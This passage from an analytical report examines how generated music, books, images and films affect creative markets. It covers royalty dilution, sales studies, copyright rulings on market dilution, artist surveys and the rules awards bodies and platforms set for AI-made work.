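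But a generated book isn't a lemon just because a model wrote it. A generated thriller can satisfy a reader who wants to be entertained, though not one who wants contact with an author. Book buyers also have help that Akerlof's car buyers lacked, including free samples, other readers' ratings and an author's earlier books. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, by the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), suggests that these help to some extent. In their sample of Amazon ebooks, those with detected AI text averaged 4.22 stars, against 4.46 for the others, and cost less than half as much.

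They also found that the number of human-written books held steady through 2025, so good sellers haven't left the market as the owners of good cars do in Akerlof's model. His mechanism could be stronger on subscription services, where every track or book costs the user the same, so users can't take a low price as a sign of poor quality.

### How much is arriving

Deezer publishes the best running count, because its software tries to detect every fully generated track uploaded to the service. In January 2025, the software detected 10,000 a day. Later figures appear in Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI-created uploads* (2026) and Deezer's announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

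| Date | Generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% | 1–2% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

The number of other tracks, calculated from the daily counts and the shares of uploads, was about 97,000 a day in November 2025 and 95,000 in April 2026. Musicians were therefore uploading about as much as before, and the generated tracks were additional. Generated tracks' share of streams is small, but between November 2025 and October 2026 it at least doubled and may have grown sixfold, while the number uploaded each day less than doubled.

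The best evidence for books comes from Amazon, where Reimers and Waldfogel counted about 100,000 new English-language ebooks a month until mid-2022 and more than 300,000 a month at the end of 2025. They ran the first 1,000 words of each book in a random sample through the AI detector Pangram, which found AI text in 30 per cent of the books from 2023, 45 per cent from 2024 and over 60 per cent from 2025. The growth in new books supports these results, because if every book beyond the old 100,000 a month came from AI, two thirds of the late-2025 books would contain AI text, which is close to what Pangram found. Nonfiction also grew, with the number of travel books rising ninefold and self-help books more than fivefold.

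At magazines, editors search through the generated work for readers. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting stories after receiving more than 500 generated ones in under three weeks. Readers never saw them, and the magazine could publish as many stories as before, but the staff had extra work and human writers had to wait until submissions reopened.

Chinese microdramas are the clearest case of a flooded market in video, with over a thousand generated serials released each day in early 2026. Comparable totals for stock images are harder to find, but in a study described below, economists examined how generated images affected others in one large marketplace.

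### What a flood does to a royalty pool

Streaming services generally pay musicians pro rata, dividing a pool of money according to each musician's share of total plays. If a service sets aside 1,000,000 dollars for a month with 100 million plays, a band with 100,000 of those plays earns 0.1 per cent of the pool, or 1,000 dollars.

If generated tracks take a share *g* of all streams, the other tracks together receive (1 − *g*) of the pool, so their income falls by *g*. This is true whether listeners play generated tracks instead of human ones or bots add new plays, because the pool doesn't grow with the number of plays. At *g* = 3 per cent, the band earns 970 dollars. This 3 per cent loss is an average, and a pianist who records music for sleep playlists would probably lose more than an opera singer.

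Excluding fraudulent streams reduces the band's loss. According to Wendel, up to 85 per cent of the streams of fully generated tracks on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent, and Deezer leaves out the fraudulent plays it catches when it calculates royalties. If *g* is 3 per cent and 85 per cent of generated streams are fraudulent, Deezer would remove 2.55 of every 100 streams. That would leave 0.45 generated streams among 97.45 paid ones, or 0.46 per cent, and the band would lose less than five dollars.

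| Generated share of all streams | Others' loss if the service removes 85% of generated streams | Others' loss if it removes none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 1% |
| 3% | 0.46% | 3% |
| 25% | 4.8% | 25% |

Deezer's own formula is more complicated, since it gives extra weight to artists with regular listeners, but the size of the effect is about right. On present figures, dilution reduces other musicians' income from Deezer by less than half a per cent. The 25 per cent row is hypothetical, and the loss there depends on whether the plays are fraudulent, because a service can exclude bot plays from the calculation but not plays by people who like the music.

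The generated share of uploads differs from *g*, though people often quote it as if it were the same. A day's uploads are all new, while a day's streams are spread over everything on the service, including decades of older recordings. A track that arrives today may collect plays for years, so the generated share of streams could keep rising even if uploads levelled off. Deezer also keeps the generated tracks it detects out of its recommendations, partly to protect the royalty pool. Its generated share of streams, 1 to 3 per cent, is therefore probably lower than the share on a service that recommends generated music like any other.

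Streaming royalties come from a shared pool, so each fraudulent play that a service misses takes a little money from every other musician. Mass production makes this fraud harder to detect. A million bot plays of one song are easy to catch, but a hundred plays each of 10,000 songs look much like ordinary listening, and until recently nobody could get 10,000 songs cheaply. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, with using bots to stream hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collecting more than ten million dollars in royalties.

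Deezer says fraud is the main reason people upload fully generated tracks. It sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits when they worry about fraud, but the stream counts fit its claim. A track that someone uploads for bots to stream is purely content, since it earns money without anyone hearing it. Such tracks are a poor guide to how people use the same software to write songs.

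### The case for abundance

Most published work went unnoticed long before generative AI. Streaming services and online shops already rank and recommend, so a bad novel at number two million on Amazon's list doesn't get in a reader's way. On this view, most generated work ends up where few people see it. Streaming figures support this, since most AI music on Spotify gets few plays, and AI music makes up a much larger share of Deezer's uploads than of its streams.

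Joel Waldfogel has long made the stronger claim that a larger supply is good for audiences. Publishers and record companies are bad at predicting hits, so some of the works they turn down would have succeeded. When digital recording and distribution became cheap, many more musicians could release music, and some of it turned out to be good. Luis Aguiar and Waldfogel argued in 2018 that these unforeseen successes made the gain to listeners much larger than predictions of each new record's sales would have suggested.

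The argument assumes that the new works are about as good as the old ones, but generated works may not be. Suppose people write 100,000 books a month, and their quality scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. About 15,900 of the books score above 60, and 135 score above 80. Then 200,000 generated books arrive, with the same standard deviation but an average of 40. They add about 4,500 books that score above 60, a rise of 29 per cent, but only about six that score above 80. Readers would then have many more decent books to choose from, but almost no more exceptional ones.

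Reimers and Waldfogel found roughly this pattern at Amazon. They measured a book's appeal mainly by how many people had rated it, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. Average appeal fell further in categories where the number of new books grew faster. The top 200 books in a category each month were no more appealing than before, but lower-ranked books were more appealing.

Reimers and Waldfogel then estimated consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay for them. Books with AI text raised it by 0.44 per cent in 2023, 3.26 per cent in 2024 and 7.23 per cent in 2025. In the first version of the paper, in January 2026, they suggested that language models could eventually raise it by a quarter to a half. They have since retitled the paper to refer to "usage" instead of "quality", and in the current summary they describe the increase with the words "only modestly".

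Even the modest figure needs care, because the model behind it leaves out search costs. It assumes readers can consider every book without effort, so adding a book can raise the surplus or leave it unchanged but never lower it. The model therefore couldn't have shown that the flood made readers worse off. Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026) argues that more choice among middling books is a modest gain if people can easily ignore the bad ones. A devoted mystery reader who checks ratings probably can, but someone looking for a guidebook, in a category that has grown ninefold, may have more trouble.

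### Do human-written books lose out?

Dilution is a claim about losses to writers, which could occur even if readers gain. In their study of 14,419 novels, Chakrabarty and colleagues measured dilution with daily sales records from one of the five biggest publishers. They ran every chapter through the AI detector Pangram and counted a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of it.

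Books with substantial AI text were 20 per cent of the titles but made only 12.1 per cent of early sales and 11.3 per cent of revenue. Books with no detected AI text were 62.9 per cent of the titles and took 72.5 per cent of revenue. These totals cover more than three years, during which the share of sales in the sample going to books with substantial AI text rose from almost none in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful of these books sold 80,431 copies in its first year.

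In the study's most striking comparison, the number of books that sold any copies in a quarter grew 19.2-fold from early 2023 to early 2026 while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. This is also the study's weakest comparison, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. The first quarter has only new books, while later quarters include a growing number of older ones that still sell a few copies. Average revenue would probably have fallen in any group of books followed this way, even if nobody had used AI.

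A fairer comparison uses each book's revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale. By this measure, revenue per book rose in 2024 and then fell, ending lower in 2025 than in 2023 in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of eight. This second decline is the best evidence for dilution, because many poorly selling AI books can lower the overall average without hurting anyone, but they can't lower the average for human-written books unless those books earn less.

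Chakrabarty and colleagues support their explanation by comparing genres. Fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction adopted AI last and used it least, and it was the only group in which human-written books earned more than books with substantial AI text, by 35 per cent. The gap between the two kinds of book was also narrower in genres with more titles in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, which pays authors from a shared fund, much like a music royalty pool.

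Two other explanations remain. Fantasy may have been popular in those years, which data from one genre can't rule out. The detector may also miss some generated text, as an earlier version did with the specially trained models in the blind prose test. If more generated books now pass as human-written and sell badly, they would lower the average for books classed as human. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite an error rate of 0.14 per cent for missed AI text. At that rate, missed text is unlikely to explain the whole fall, but the rate applies only to the kinds of text in the detector's evaluation.

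Reimers and Waldfogel's results are more encouraging for writers. Authors who were already publishing before 2023 released more books afterwards, and human-written books attracted about as many ratings as before. One of the two studies sampled all 30 of Amazon's categories, while the other covered only self-published genre fiction, where readers want familiar plots and generated books can probably replace human-written ones most easily. An author can also publish more books and earn less from each. These differences don't fully explain why ratings held steady while revenue fell, and the number of releases is a poor measure of how well writers are doing.

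The signs of crowding out are clearer for images. Goldberg and Lam (2025) compared a market for creative goods before and after generated images entered it, and found that they replaced other images and reduced their production. The quality and variety of the images on sale still rose. Customers benefited, but there was less room in the market for the people who had been making images. Their lost income and jobs are a question of fairness as much as of economics.

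### Market dilution in copyright law

The argument about flooding entered American copyright law through fair use, a defence for people who copy protected work without permission. Courts weigh four factors, and the fourth is how the copying affects the market for the original. The usual harm is that people buy the copy instead of the original. AI companies copy enormous numbers of books to train their models, but a generated romance novel usually isn't a copy of any one of them.

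In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office proposed a broader view of harm, called market dilution. *US Copyright Office draft on AI training is sparking controversy* quotes the Office's admission that it was entering "uncharted territory". The Office reasoned that if thousands of generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model trained on. It added that generated work can also dilute royalty pools. *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, explains that this harm doesn't require any generated book to resemble a particular human one.

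Two federal judges in California disagreed about the theory a month later. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup rejected it, comparing the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce a lot of competing books. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* notes that there was no evidence that the company's models had produced copies of the authors' work. Anthropic later agreed to one of the largest settlements in American copyright history. *Training on Trial* (2026) explains that the settlement followed from Alsup's finding that the company had infringed copyright by using pirated copies, though people sometimes cite it as a victory over generated books.

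Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) reports that Chhabria repeatedly asked at the hearing whether generated work could flood the market. He ruled for Meta because the writers who sued had produced no evidence that it did. The case would have gone to trial if they had presented any "meaningful evidence on market dilution at all", according to the ruling as quoted by the lawyers Winters and Mechling (2025).

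Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, present their book study as the kind of evidence Chhabria wanted. The study addresses his question about whether generated books reduce the sales of human-written ones, but it doesn't show that copying particular books caused the loss. A model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books might flood the market just as badly, and authors would then have the same grievance but no copying to sue over. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that competition without copying is not infringement, so a court would also have to decide how much smaller the flood would have been without the copied books.

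The first federal appeal ruling on AI training came on 29 September 2026. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) reports that the Third Circuit rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had trained its legal search engine on material from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service. Companies with generative models have less reason to worry than that title suggests, at least about dilution. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) points out that Ross's system generated no new text and competed directly with Westlaw. The case therefore concerned the older kind of market harm, in which one product takes another's customers.

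The largest test is a group of cases that news publishers and authors, including George R. R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. In autumn 2026 the companies were asking Judge Sidney Stein in New York to decide the fair-use question without a trial. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 56 briefs from outside groups, at least 44 of which discuss market dilution. The Association of American Publishers warned that its members could lose revenue and visibility to a flood of books built on the ones they publish. Unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre novelists would worry more about being replaced on Amazon as the models improved.

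Their opponents mostly don't deny that this could happen. The Authors Alliance, which represents writers who favour broad fair use, calls it "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep other people's romances off the market if they don't copy hers. The Alliance also warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". A court that accepted dilution as a harm might one day have to apply the same rule to a person who reads hundreds of romances and then quickly writes many more.

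That is a real risk, though a judge could limit the rule to copying on a scale no reader could manage. In *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (R Street Institute, December 2026), Wayne Brough likewise argues that competition isn't infringement. That may be right about copyright, but the economic complaint remains, because a flood of generated work can take just as many sales without breaking the law.

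## Who gains and who loses

Courts may take years to decide whether dilution counts as a harm in copyright law, but economists have already measured some of its effects on makers and buyers. The best evidence comes from stock images. In December 2022 one of the largest stock-image marketplaces announced that it would let artists sell AI-generated images, and the policy took effect six months later. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied the policy's effects in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, using data on about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists.

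Two of the marketplace's rules made this possible. Artists had to label generated images and could lose their accounts for lying. The marketplace also kept generated images out of searches for brands such as Starbucks and Chanel because of copyright worries. Goldberg and Lam treated each search term as a small market and compared the branded terms with ordinary ones such as "tennis ball", a method called difference-in-differences. Other changes, such as a cut in advertising budgets, should have affected both groups about equally, so Goldberg and Lam attribute the remaining difference to generated images. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives updated results.

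| Change after the marketplace admitted generated images | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Images sold | +82% | −28% |

Suppose the marketplace used to sell 100 pictures a month in one of these markets. On these figures it now sells 182, with 72 made without AI and 110 generated with AI. Every picture costs the same and the artist gets a third of the price, so artists as a group earn more, but those who work without AI earn 28 per cent less. The marketplace and its new sellers gain, and buyers have more pictures to choose from.

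Some of the artists who seem to have left may have switched to generating images. Photographers may also have moved from tennis balls to Starbucks cups, which would enlarge the comparison group and exaggerate the loss. Goldberg and Lam tried a different comparison group to check for this and got similar results. They also found that human artists began leaving in the six months between the policy's announcement and its start, so part of the decline came from expected rather than actual competition.

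Buyers gain less than the totals suggest. The 2025 version of the study reported more variety, but Goldberg's update finds that generated images cluster heavily in a few kinds of picture, which may limit their value. Human artists responded by moving into niches. In the 2025 version, their output fell by about 17 per cent in searches for pictures of people, where the marketplace requires a signed release from anyone recognizable, and by about 23 per cent elsewhere. A legal rule can therefore protect some human work even if it was written for another purpose.

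### Illustrators, photographers and writers

Pixiv is a Japanese website where artists post pictures in the style of anime and manga. In October 2022 the company behind NovelAI released an image generator that was unusually good at this style. It was much less useful for comics because it couldn't keep a character looking the same from one panel to the next. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this difference to measure the generator's effect by comparing illustrators with comic artists.

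Over the next six months, illustrators who already used the site uploaded 10.1 per cent fewer pictures than expected from the comparison with comic artists. Those who linked to websites where they sold their work uploaded 14.3 per cent fewer. New illustrations also got fewer bookmarks. Illustrators cut back most if they drew characters from franchises that attracted many AI-generated pictures.

The gains went mostly to newcomers rather than to the established artists who lost out. Fewer than half a per cent of existing artists took up AI as their main tool, and illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90 per cent of the generated pictures. A newcomer using AI uploaded about 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator. However, these figures measure uploads, not income, and a fall of a tenth is far from a collapse.

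Buyers of commissioned art benefited on one Chinese platform where clients hire artists. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) found in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* that prices there fell after a good image generator became available, while orders and total revenue rose. Total revenue can rise even if many artists earn less, because more people may be sharing it.

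The best-known study of freelance writers, by Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, compared job posts on a freelancing platform. It found that posts for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent after ChatGPT appeared, relative to jobs that need manual skills. Posts for image-making fell by 17 per cent after image generators arrived. Plagiarism Today's *Does AI Replace Human Creators?* (2024) points out that growth in the writing and coding jobs had peaked in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and that image jobs had peaked earlier still. The declines became steeper after the AI tools appeared. AI probably made an existing slump worse, so its share of the losses is hard to isolate.

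Surveys of artists give much larger numbers. The 58 per cent in PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) comes from a survey by the Association of Photographers in the UK, which about 600 of its 3,000 members answered. Photographers who had lost work had more reason to respond. The respondents reported that their incomes had risen by 10 per cent in a year, although commissions were falling. According to IFOW, a British research institute that studies work, 39 per cent of novelists say generative AI has reduced their income.

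In two Japanese surveys, the share of artists who had lost income to AI varied with whom the researchers asked. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that 22 per cent of about 300 visual artists had lost income to AI in the past year, mostly because companies ordered less. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* describes another survey, in which the figure was about 12 per cent and 2.7 per cent had lost more than half their income. Artists in that survey said that clients asked for AI use, shorter deadlines and lower fees.

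Broader labour statistics show less disruption. In *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, published by the Association for Cultural Economics International, Christos Makridis compares artistic occupations where language models could do many of the tasks with those where they could do few. He reports no clear collapse in earnings and uncertain effects on employment, though working hours changed more noticeably. Artists mostly used AI for early ideas, drafts and routine tasks.

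These results can all be true. Makridis's averages include salaried designers and actors and people who draw for small fees, and they may miss artists who have left for other jobs. The losses so far seem to fall mainly on people who sell single, replaceable pieces to companies. Such work would also count as content under the three tests, and it was poorly paid before AI could do it.

### The forecast for music

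In *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (December 2024), CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters, directors and other authors, forecast that generative AI would put 24 per cent of music creators' revenue and 21 per cent of film and television creators' revenue at risk by 2028. Journalists and campaigners still quote these figures. CISAC commissioned them from the consulting firm PMP Strategy, which used market data, case studies and interviews with people in the industry. CISAC wanted governments to regulate AI, so it had an interest in a high estimate.

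PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) measures the 24 per cent loss against a hypothetical 2028 without generative AI, not against today's income. It estimates the loss at 4 billion euros that year and 10 billion over five years. Income could therefore keep rising even if the forecast is correct.

Royalties grew by 6.6 per cent in 2024 across music and the other arts covered by CISAC's *Global Collections Report 2025* (2025). Schlinger (2026), in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*, reports that they grew by another 11.3 per cent in 2025, to a record of about 15.5 billion euros. But 52 per cent of that increase came from an American collecting organization counted for the first time. Without it, growth was about 5.4 per cent, slightly slower than in the two years before.

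If the forecast loss of 4 billion euros is 24 per cent of music creators' income, they would earn about 16.7 billion in 2028 without AI and about 12.7 billion with it. CISAC's societies already collected about 14 billion for music in 2025, including the new member's share. If both totals cover the same royalties, income would have to fall by 2028 for the forecast to come true, and it has not yet begun to fall.

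The timing also looks doubtful. If losses rose steadily from zero in 2024 to 4 billion in 2028, they would add up to the forecast's 10 billion and would have reached 1 billion in 2025. Royalties would then have grown by more than 12 per cent that year without AI, about twice the usual rate, which is hard to believe. Either the losses are smaller than PMP Strategy predicted or most of them are still to come. The second is possible because the firm expected generated music to grow rapidly and take about 20 per cent of streaming revenue by 2028, many times its present share of streams on Deezer.

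Record companies' worldwide revenue also rose, by 6.4 per cent to 31.7 billion dollars in 2025, according to Media Confidential's *Streaming Boosts Music Revenues* (2026). None of these totals show how the money is divided, and a composer of background tracks could lose most of their income even in a record year for the industry. PMP Strategy expected the worst losses among music libraries, which supply background tracks, and translators who work on dubbing and subtitles. It thought generated music could take 60 per cent of the libraries' revenue, and that the translators could lose 56 per cent of theirs.

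### Films that nobody would have funded

Kévin Mendiboure, who made *Catacombs* alone, would probably not have found a studio to pay for it. AI generators let people like him make films without paying for actors, sets and a crew, and remove the need for much of the training required to manage them. Thorbecke made the same argument about the festival films that surprised her.

Some established producers now see benefits in AI-generated film. Jeffrey Katzenberg, who co-founded DreamWorks, announced an AI studio in autumn 2026. TechRadar's *‘There is nothing like human’* reports that he had considered AI output "slop" until a few months earlier, and that he expects cheaper production to lead to more films and new ways of telling stories. The same article describes *The Gifted*, a generated trailer for a film that didn't exist, which won a competition that puts 2.5 million dollars towards making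 the feature. The trailer served as a pitch, and a newcomer would previously have needed a crew to make one that looked like a studio film.

It is hard to know how many of these films depended on AI, because makers who credit the tool can't be sure what would have happened without it. Kane Parsons was a teenager when he started his *Backrooms* horror series on YouTube with free 3D software, and in 2026 it became a successful feature film. Cheap tools had already opened filmmaking to people with a lot of time and patience. AI generators also open it to people who have less of either, or whose ideas need a crowd or a battle scene.

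People who already have skill may gain less. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which AI helped professional illustrators reach a decent picture quickly but made further effort less rewarding. Many stopped early and accepted a worse final picture to save time. *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) reports more encouraging results. Artists using image generators became more productive, and the most novel pictures became more novel over time even as the average picture became less novel.

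Both results fit what happened with books on Amazon, where readers got more decent choices but the most popular titles were no more appealing. Someone who needs only an adequate illustration for a newsletter gains a lot from having many cheap images to choose from. But a client who wants an illustrator's best work may have to pay for the extra days it takes, since the illustrator now has less reason to spend them.

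### What young audiences want

If audiences refuse to watch generated films, the access will be worth little. Surveys from 2026 suggest a good deal of resistance, particularly among people in their late teens and twenties. *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes a 22-year-old who spotted a generated animated sequence in Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* and found it off-putting. Roth admitted to using AI and received a lot of abuse online. The article also draws on a survey by the research firm NRG. Фильм Про's *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»* (roughly, "Generation Z against 'AI slop'") reports that nearly two thirds of the survey's Generation Z respondents, born from about 1997 to 2012, thought it unacceptable to create main characters with AI.

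Younger children seem more curious about AI than older teenagers. *How are young people redefining modern filmmaking?* (Stevenson, 2026) quotes a University of California, Los Angeles study in which 44.2 per cent of 10- to 13-year-olds found AI fascinating, while 27.4 per cent of 19-year-olds answered "doom". *YouTube Is the Top Storytelling Platform for Gen Z and Gen Alpha* (Cobb, 2026) also reports that opinions of AI worsen with age. A single survey can't show whether today's children will stay curious as they grow up, which producers planning for 2035 would want to know. The answers also concern AI in general, and a 19-year-old who dreads its effect on jobs may still enjoy a generated film.

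The director Christopher Nolan thinks AI has arrived at "exactly the wrong time" for filmmaking. He points to Generation Z's rejection of it and praises the practical ingenuity of two young directors, Parsons and Curry Barker (Lindsay, 2026, *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'*). *Gen Z reshaping the modern box office* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that 61 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 24 who use the internet had been to the cinema in the past six months, compared with 52 per cent of all ages, and credits them with the success of Parsons's *Backrooms* and Barker's *Obsession*. That shows an appetite for new films by young directors, but not that audiences chose the films because no AI was involved.

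People don't always behave as they say they will. Edelblum and Poe's listeners mostly said they preferred human music, but an AI label didn't lower their ratings. The stock-image buyers could see which pictures were generated and bought them in large numbers. But those buyers wanted something to illustrate an article, while filmgoers pay for a story and its characters, so the surveys may predict cinema audiences better than they would predict stock-image buyers. A fairer test would sell tickets to a clearly labelled AI film alongside a similar film made without AI, and compare the sales.

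### Will human work become more valuable?

Some people expect the flood of AI-generated work to help human artists. Buyers often pay more for what remains scarce when other things become abundant, and AI cannot produce another painting by a particular painter's hand. Anny Shaw, writing for Art Basel, argues that the art market has long valued scarcity, authorship and reputation, and will probably value them more as slop spreads. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a computer simulation in which AI lowers the cost of execution and raises the premium on intent. However, the simulation's results depend on its assumptions, and Art Basel has an interest in this view because it runs fairs that sell scarce works.

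The record business offers some support for this. Vinyl sales rose 13.7 per cent in 2025, though that was their nineteenth annual increase in a row, so AI can't have started the trend. Royalties from live performance and music played in public places also grew, by 7.7 per cent. People are clearly willing to pay for physical records and live music, which streaming can't replace.

But scarcity raises the price only of things people already want. Thousands of unknown painters make unique pictures that nobody buys, and generated posters compete with their cheaper work. Collectors who pay more for human authorship will probably look for names that others recognize, which is why Shaw also warns that money may concentrate among a few famous artists and technology companies. A premium for human work could exist without helping most artists. Scarcity would help an average thriller writer only if readers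 already knew the name.

Buyers who can't tell whether a person made a drawing will pay the premium for human work only to artists they trust, so Makridis expects reliable records of where work came from to become economically important. Such records would help unknown artists more than famous ones, but they would help neither where buyers don't care who made the picture, as with most stock images.

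### Work taken without consent

Many artists object less to competing with AI than to how companies trained the models. Goldberg and Lam cite an estimate that Midjourney trained on more than 100 million images without their owners' consent. In January 2026 five British organizations of writers, performers, musicians, illustrators and photographers published a joint report, *Brave New World?*, based on surveys of their members. London Freelance Branch's *Tell your MP now about the Brave New World of 'AI'* lists the report's demands, which begin with "consent first" and include licences, payment and openness about training data. The filmmaker and peer Beeban Kidron, who wrote the report's foreword, called the government's policy "one of the greatest acts of theft in modern history", according to The Stage's *On the brink*.

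Consent affects what people who lose work to AI can fairly complain about. A portrait painter who lost customers to the camera in 1850 was unlucky, but nobody had built the camera from the painter's portraits. An illustrator whose drawings helped to train an image model contributed, without being asked or paid, to the product that now takes illustrators' commissions. Defenders of AI training usually reply that human artists also learn from other people's work without permission. That is a good reply to anyone who claims to own a style, but a weaker defence of copying whole archives to build a commercial product, because students don't learn that way.

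Working out what each artist is owed is difficult. Liang and Lu's *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes that a generated work should infringe on an existing one if the model couldn't have produced it without that work in its training data. But a model trained on millions of landscapes could usually manage without any one of them, so each landscape painter might have no claim, even though the model couldn't paint a landscape if all their pictures were removed. Paying artists as a group avoids that problem. Marketing Science Institute's *Is GenAI Content Creation Fair Use?* adds that making companies pay would raise the cost of generating images and so slow the crowding out of human artists.

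The objection also affects what people are willing to pay for and share. Someone can refuse a generated film because of how it was made, just as they can refuse a well-made shirt because of the factory it came from, though the surveys of young audiences don't separate this motive from a dislike of how the films look. The Association of Photographers found 46 per cent fewer pictures on public view on its members' websites, and thinks fear of scraping is the most likely reason. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which photographers uploaded less when AI companies trained on their pictures. Audiences then have fewer pictures to see, whether or not they use a generator.

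None of the six definitions of art requires the maker to have had permission to use the materials, so a lack of permission does not stop a generated film from being art under any of them. In 1991 an American judge ruled that the rapper Biz Markie had infringed copyright by sampling a Gilbert O'Sullivan song without permission, and the record company had to stop selling the album, but the track was still music. Someone who agrees with Vlaad that a work's history counts towards its overall worth could value a film less because it used artists' work without permission. A juror who marks films down for this has to be consistent, because a hand-drawn film with one generated background may rely on the same model, and so the same unpaid artists, as a fully generated film.

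## How awards bodies, copyright offices and platforms decide

Awards bodies, copyright offices and platforms already have rules for AI-generated work, each with only a few criteria. These institutions have to write their rules in advance and apply them to thousands of works, whereas a juror who marks a film down for its training data can explain the decision to the other jurors.

| Body | Rule | What it tests | What it leaves open |
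|---|---|---|---|
| Oscars, acting and writing | A human must perform the role, with consent, and a human must write the screenplay | Human authorship | Roles with a human voice and a generated face |
| Oscars, animated feature | People must create the characters' movement | Human craft | How much help from software is too much |
| US Copyright Office | Copyright covers what a person contributed, and prompts alone are not enough | Human control | Tools that follow instructions more closely |
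| Beijing Internet Court (2023) | A prompted picture can have copyright | Personal choices | How many choices are enough |
| Grammys (since 2023) | A person must contribute meaningfully to whatever the category rewards | Human authorship | What counts as meaningful |
| Billboard charts (2025) | Generated songs can chart | Popularity | Who or what made the song |
| Swedish national chart (January 2026) | Mainly generated songs can't chart | Human authorship | Where "mainly" begins |
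| Deezer | Fully generated tracks get a label and no recommendations, and fraudulent plays earn nothing | Origin and fraud | Partly generated tracks |
| Spotify (September 2025) | Generated music can stay, but not unauthorised voice clones or spam | Impersonation, spam, voluntary disclosure | Makers who disclose nothing |
| Bandcamp (January 2026) | No music generated wholly or in substantial part | Human authorship | How an accused musician can prove innocence |
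| Amazon's self-publishing service (since 2023) | Publishers must tell Amazon about generated text, images and translations | Disclosure to the shop | Whether readers find out |

None of these rules tests a work's quality. Oscar and Grammy voters judge that later, among the eligible works.

### Human performers and writers at the Oscars

In *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences limited the acting awards to roles credited in the film's legal billing and "demonstrably performed by humans with their ...". Screenplays "must be human-authored". The Academy may also ask filmmakers how they used generative AI and what people contributed.

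For everything else, the rule is that AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances, and voters should consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship". The Academy adopted this wording a year earlier on the advice of its Science and Technology Council, according to its announcement of the rules for the 98th Oscars. Binns and Thomas (2026) link the stricter 2026 rules to two films from the 2025 awards season, *The Brutalist*, which used AI to modify voices, and *Emilia Pérez*, which used voice cloning. They point out that the Academy still hasn't banned AI and leaves voters to decide whether people drove a film's creative direction.

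Performance and consent are separate conditions, since an actor can agree to the use of his face in a film without performing in it. The Academy declined to say whether a forthcoming AI-generated performance by Val Kilmer would qualify, and told Euronews (2026) that it would review such roles case by case.

### The ruling on *Gods Don't Give Gifts*

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* is a science-fiction feature by Zack London, who posts as Gossip Goblin. People wrote and voiced it, and an AI model generated its pictures. Its producer, the AI company Fable, entered it for the animated feature Oscar, but it was not on the list of eligible animated films that the Academy published on 23 November 2026. The list had 38 films, a record according to Lang's *Oscars 2027* (2026).

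Cartoon Contender's *2027 Oscars* (2026) cites a report by the film site IndieWire that the Academy's Animation Branch had rejected the film because it didn't fit the category's definition. Under that definition, characters or objects in an animated film seem alive "by having movement created for them, by any human means".

The Academy's *Special Rules for the Animated Feature Film Award* (2024) defined animation by technique, as movement made frame by frame, and listed examples such as hand drawing, stop-motion and computer animation. Its 2025 rules instead defined animation as "the craft of human creation and manipulation of images". The older definition probably wouldn't have helped Fable, since video models generally produce a sequence of frames together.

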